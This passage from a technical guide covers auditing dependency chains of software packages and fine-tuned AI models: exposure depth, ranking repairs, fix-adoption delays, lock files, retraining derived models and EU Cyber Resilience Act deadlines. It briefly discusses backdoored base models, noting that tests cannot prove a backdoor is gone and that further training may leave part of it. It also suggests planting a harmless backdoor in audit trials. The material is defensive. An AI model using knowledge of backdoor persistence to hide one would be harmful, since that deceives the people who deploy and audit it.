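- M0's weakness has a 0.8 chance of passing to M1. If it does, it has a 0.5 chance of passing from M1 to M2.

Both probabilities are invented. (They are the same two numbers as in the earlier illustration, in the opposite order.) The expected exposures are now:

| Flawed component | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | Total |
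|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| loader | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| http-lib | 1 | None | None | 0 | 1 |
| M0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 | None | 2.2 |
| Total | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2 | 0 | 6.2 |

The average number of exposures is 6.2, since the actual number is five, six or seven, with probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40%. Only two, both in S3, are at depth one. The other 4.2 (68%) are at depth two or more. Two of the three systems still exposed, S1 and S2, have no exposure at depth one, so a check of direct dependencies would pass them as clean.

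M1's 0.8 chance of inheriting the weakness is an invented number. If it were 0.2, the total would fall to 5.3, with 3.3 (62%) at depth two or more. That share stays between 60% and 69% for any chance from 0 to 1, so most exposures are deep whichever value is used. The case for remaking M1 does depend on the value, because at 0.2 the benefit to S2 would fall from 0.8 expected exposures to 0.2.

The report should keep the two exposures that the auditor dismissed, with the reasons for dismissing them, because either could return. A change to S4's code could add a path to loader, and someone could switch files-tool back on. "Disabled" has to mean that the tool server doesn't start, because if S4's agent merely lacks permission to use the tools, http-lib may still be running inside the server.

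### Ranking the repairs

Suppose corrected releases of loader and http-lib exist, and M0's publisher has released a repaired model. The current release of serve still requires the old loader, but files-tool accepts the new http-lib. The severity ratings below are also invented.

| Repair | Expected exposures removed | Severity | What it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the corrected loader into S1 and S2 | 2 | Critical | A new release of serve, or an override |
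| Update loader in S3 | 1 | Critical | A version change by S3's team |
| Replace M0 in S3 | 1 | High | Tests of the repaired model |
| Remake M1 and replace it in S2 | 0.8 | High | More fine-tuning, then tests |
| Remake M2 and replace it in S1 | 0.4 | High | The new M1, then more fine-tuning and tests |
| Update http-lib in S1 | 1 | Moderate | A rebuild of files-tool |

The table sorts repairs by severity, then by the number of exposures they remove. If it sorted by exposures alone, the http-lib update would come before remaking M1. Converting the severity ratings to numbers and multiplying them by the exposures would be a mistake, because nobody has established that a critical flaw is, say, three times as bad as a moderate one.

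The feasibility of a repair affects its schedule more than its ranking. S3's team can update loader in minutes and should do it the same day. Rebuilding files-tool is also quick, so it need not be left until last. Remaking M2 has to wait for the new M1, however severe the weakness is.

Severity also depends on what the affected system can access. A flaw that attackers are already using should be repaired first, whatever its rating.

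A repair can remove many exposures yet leave few systems free of known flaws. Correcting loader everywhere removes three of the 6.2 expected exposures, but S1 still has http-lib, S3 still has M0, and S2 has only a 20% chance of being clean. Robinson and colleagues found the same pattern in npm. An auditor should therefore report how many systems each repair helps and how many it clears completely.

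### Who has to act

At depth one, the system's own team can make the repair. S3's developers chose loader, so they can choose a newer version.

S2 depends on loader at depth two, through serve. If serve accepted a range of versions that included the corrected loader, S2's team would only have to refresh its lock file and rebuild. The auditor should check for this first, because it is the easiest repair. In the example, serve requires the old version, so its maintainers have to publish a new release. S1 is one step further from loader. Once the new serve is out, agentkit has to accept it, which may require another release, and only then can S1's team update.

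A team that doesn't control the intermediate package has three options:

| Option | Who acts | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override the version | The system's team | The repair can happen the same day | serve may not work with the new loader |
| Wait for an intermediate release | serve's maintainers, perhaps agentkit's, then the team | The maintainers can adapt their code and test it | The release may take months or never come |
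| Replace the intermediate component | The system's team | The team no longer depends on slow maintainers | It takes the most work, and the new component brings its own dependencies |

An override makes the installer use a particular version of a package even if another package specifies a different one. In npm, developers set this in the `overrides` field of the project's `package.json`. The setting works only for the project being installed, so a package's maintainers can't use it to protect the people who install their package. S1 and S2 would each need their own override.

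The team should test the functions of serve that use loader, since serve's maintainers never promised that serve would work with the new version of loader. The team also has to remove the override once serve updates its own loader requirement, because an override left in place can hold loader at a version that later turns out to be flawed.

For a critical flaw, it is often sensible to override the version now and ask serve's maintainers for a release at the same time. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that such requests sometimes work for Python packages.

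### How long fixes take to arrive

The wait for a fix grows with the flaw's depth. In *Out of Sight, Still at Risk*, Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues (2025) followed 2,676 flaws through about 132,000 Maven projects and measured the time from a flaw's publication to the first release free of it, at each level of dependents. Level 0 appears to be the flawed package itself, so the other levels match depth as used here.

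| Depth | Mean days until clean | Median days until clean | Median days from last affected release to next release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 215 | 65 | 62 |
| 1 | 429 | 140 | 40 |
| 2 | 597 | 334 | 40 |
| 3 | 792 | 355 | 41 |
| 5 | 1,145 | 676 | 39 |
| 10 | 2,075 | 1,822 | 41 |

Przymus and colleagues fitted a line to the means and found that each extra level adds about 190 days. The line fits these 11 averages very well (R² = 0.99), but individual packages vary widely. At depth two, a quarter of the cases were clean within 133 days, while another quarter took more than 699. The levels also cover different flaws. A flaw can reach depth ten only if its package has a very long chain of dependents, and such flaws may take longer to clear for reasons other than depth.

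The last column hardly changes with depth, so the researchers conclude that delay builds up along the chain and not within any one level. The column only partly supports this conclusion, because its times start at a package's last affected release and leave out any earlier releases in which the maintainers kept the flawed dependency.

In npm, flaws are usually fixed quickly, but dependent packages are slow to adopt the fixes. In *Dependency Practices for Vulnerability Mitigation*, Javan Jafari, Costa and colleagues (2023) used data up to January 2020 to study 458 flaws and 201,027 packages that installed an affected version. Fixes appeared a mean of 1.17 days after disclosure, largely because researchers usually tell maintainers privately before disclosing a flaw. Dependents took a mean of 192.5 days to adopt them.

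Hardly any package was close to that mean. The median was zero, and about 64% of the packages got the fix within a day, presumably because their version ranges already allowed it. Another 74,909 packages (37%) had not adopted a fix when the data ended. Few fell in between, and only 546 took between two days and two weeks. If a rebuild doesn't bring in the fix, an auditor shouldn't expect it to arrive soon.

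Version ranges matter because maintainers don't always publish fixes as patch releases, the smallest kind of update. More than 30% of the fixes came in minor or major releases, which can also add features or change how a package works. A package that automatically accepts only patch releases would miss those fixes.

*No Vulnerability Data, No Problem* (Rahman, Paramitha et al., 2025) measured how long Python packages on PyPI kept a flawed direct dependency after a fix was available. Most averaged less than 281 days per flawed dependency, but a long tail took much longer. The study left out packages with no release in the previous two years, so delays across the full registry are probably longer.

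Two studies can help a team choose a replacement for serve. Javan Jafari and colleagues found that packages with flexible version ranges and regular releases tended to adopt fixes sooner, although releasing more often than about once every four months made no further difference. Rahman and colleagues found that packages slow to make ordinary updates also tended to be slow with security updates (a correlation of 0.5). They also found that the number of dependents was almost no help in predicting how quickly a package updated, so a popular package isn't necessarily a responsive one.

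### Pinning and lock files

A team can reduce the risk of malicious updates by pinning dependencies to exact versions, but pinning also blocks fixes. He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025) measured both effects in *Pinning Is Futile*, using 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 GitHub projects. They rebuilt each project's dependencies at five dates over a year, once with its real version ranges and once with every direct dependency pinned.

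| Average per project | Original ranges | Direct dependencies pinned |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies with known flaws | 2.13 | 2.70 |
| Outdated direct dependencies | 5.96 | 8.78 |
| Links that still accept new versions automatically | 432 | 428 |

Pinning raised the number of flawed dependencies by 27%. It barely changed the number of links through which a malicious update could arrive, because most of those links are between other people's packages, where the project's pins have no effect.

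In large projects, pinning can even add such links. If a project pins package D to version 1.2.0 while one of its dependencies requires 1.3 or later, npm installs both versions, and each can bring in its own dependencies with open ranges. In He and colleagues' statistical model, pinning becomes counterproductive at about 498 dependencies, a size that 26% of the GitHub projects exceeded. Most other package managers allow only one version of each package, so the same conflict would make the installation fail.

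The simulation probably overstates the downside of pinning for a careful team. It pinned each package to the lowest version in its range and assumed that nobody updated anything for a year. It also counted links that an attacker could use, not actual attacks.

The researchers recommend that application developers use a lock file, which also pins the versions of transitive packages. If the launcher had used a lock file with the older litellm release, the malicious one would have stayed out of the MCP server that Cursor started. The team still has to check the locked versions against new advisories and update them deliberately.

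npm packages can't pass their lock files on to the projects that install them. He and colleagues simulated what would happen if they could. If the maintainers of 100 well-chosen packages locked their dependencies and reviewed every update, the average reach of an attack on one of npm's 1,000 most influential packages would fall by 76%. With the pinning that npm allows today, the reduction would be 30%. Both figures assume that the maintainers review updates immediately and catch every malicious one.

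### Repairing models made from a flawed parent

Models have no equivalent of an override. If M0 has weights W₀ and fine-tuning changed them by C, M1's weights are:

W₀ + C

Suppose the publisher repairs M0 by adding R to its weights. The repaired M0 has weights W₀ + R, but M1 still has W₀ + C. The new release can remove only S3's share of the 2.2 expected exposures to M0's weakness, and only after S3's team installs it.

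Someone could add the repair directly to M1, giving W₀ + R + C. But C was learned for the old weights, so the resulting model may lose some of M1's skill or keep some of the weakness. It needs the same tests as any other new model.

The more reliable repair is to remake each derivative in order:

1. Test the repaired M0 for the weakness, and check that it still does its ordinary work.
2. Fine-tune the repaired M0 with the data and settings that produced M1.
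3. Test the new M1 with the same probes as before, alongside an unrelated model.
4. Repeat the fine-tuning and tests for M2, starting from the new M1.
5. Remake any adapters and quantised copies, and test the exact files that the systems will load.
6. Replace the deployed files and compare their hashes with those of the tested ones.

An adapter trained for the old M0 needs retraining, and a distilled model needs new training on the repaired teacher's outputs.

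The tests have to cover more than the original weakness, because the new M1 may have a problem that the old one didn't, such as weaker refusals. If M1's weakness came from its own fine-tuning data and not from M0, fine-tuning on the same data again will bring it back.

If the weakness is a backdoor with an unknown trigger, no practical set of tests can show that the repair removed it. A record showing that M1's makers started from weights that never contained the backdoor is better evidence than passed tests. The publisher of M0 should therefore say whether it made the repair from an earlier, clean copy or only trained the flawed model further, because further training can leave part of a backdoor in place.

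Sometimes nobody can remake M1, because its author has left or no longer has the training data. S2's team can then switch to a model from another family, or try to train the weakness out of M1 itself. Until one of those succeeds, the team can limit what M1 can access, so that a failure does less damage.

### What to demand of an audit report

A reader who didn't take part in the audit needs enough information to judge what it could have missed. The last column compares each item with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and the two sets of guidance on bills of materials described earlier, from CISA and the G7.

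| The report should state | Why the reader needs it | Official requirement or guidance |
|---|---|---|
| The date of the inventory and of each database search | A later release or advisory can change the result | CISA asks for a new bill of materials with each release |
| How many links of each type it covers | Good package records can hide missing model or tool records | The Act requires at least top-level dependencies; CISA asks for all components; the G7 list includes model lineage and data flows |
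| Which components nobody checked | An unchecked component isn't a clean one | CISA asks authors to mark unknown information, which is not the same as an untested component |
| Both depth measures, before and after the tests | One counts missed exposures and the other counts systems wrongly passed as clean | None |
| The test behind each dismissed finding | A missing call path or a passed model test may be wrong | The Act requires regular security tests, but not this record |
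| The results of a trial with planted flaws | The reader can see how much the audit tends to miss | None |

In the example, the two depth measures were 78% and 75% before the tests and 68% and 67% after. Reporting only the later figures would hide how much the result depends on the two dismissals and the two invented probabilities.

In a trial with planted flaws, someone outside the audit team adds harmless test cases to a copy of the systems, and the auditors search without knowing where they are. For packages, the organiser can add a fictional advisory to a private copy of the database, naming a real package several levels down. Other test cases could include:

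- a copied source file with no package name
- a pickle file that does nothing except write a line to a log
- a model whose parent was given a harmless backdoor before fine-tuning
- a tool whose description changed after approval
- a function that the program reaches only through a plugin registry, to see whether the auditor wrongly dismisses it.

The report should give the results separately for each type of link, because an auditor may find every planted package but none of the planted models. Even if the audit finds all ten planted flaws of one type, its true detection rate could be as low as about 74%, at 95% confidence, because so small a trial leaves a lot of uncertainty. The organiser should also include some harmless lookalikes, since an auditor who flags everything would find every planted flaw.

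The trial also helps readers interpret the number of real findings. If the audit caught 80% of the planted package flaws and found 40 real ones, the systems probably contain about 50 real flaws. This estimate assumes the real flaws are as easy to find as the planted ones, but they may well be harder.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires, and when

The Act covers hardware and software products sold in the European Union. Its main obligations, including the bill of materials, apply from 11 December 2027. In July 2026 the European Commission published non-binding guidance to help companies prepare, according to its *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*.

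The bill of materials must cover "at the very least the top-level dependencies" of the product. In the four-system example, a list of only those dependencies would omit the components behind 4.2 of the 6.2 expected exposures. The Act also requires manufacturers to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, take due care when they include outside components, and handle vulnerabilities in those components throughout the support period. These duties are not limited to top-level dependencies, so a manufacturer that lists nothing deeper may have trouble fulfilling them.

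A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must also report it to whoever maintains the component. If the manufacturer has written a fix, it must share the code or documentation. For a flaw like the one in loader, this could get a fix sooner to everyone else who depends on the component.

The essential requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act don't mention base models or derivatives, so a manufacturer could produce the required list of software dependencies without tracing where a model came from. An AI system that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk can meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements by meeting those of the Cyber Resilience Act, but the AI Act's separate requirements for accuracy and robustness still apply.

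Products already on the market before 11 December 2027 generally fall under the Act only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them after that date, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains. The exception is the duty to report, which has applied since 11 September 2026 and covers older products too. Manufacturers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe security incidents. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting gives these deadlines for an exploited vulnerability:

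- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of it
- a full notification within 72 hours
- a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available.

Addleshaw Goddard notes that the Act doesn't require manufacturers to search all their old products for such cases. But an audit can make a manufacturer aware of one, which starts the 24-hour deadline. A manufacturer that commissions an audit should decide beforehand who will send the warning, and have the auditor report any sign of active exploitation immediately rather than in the final report.
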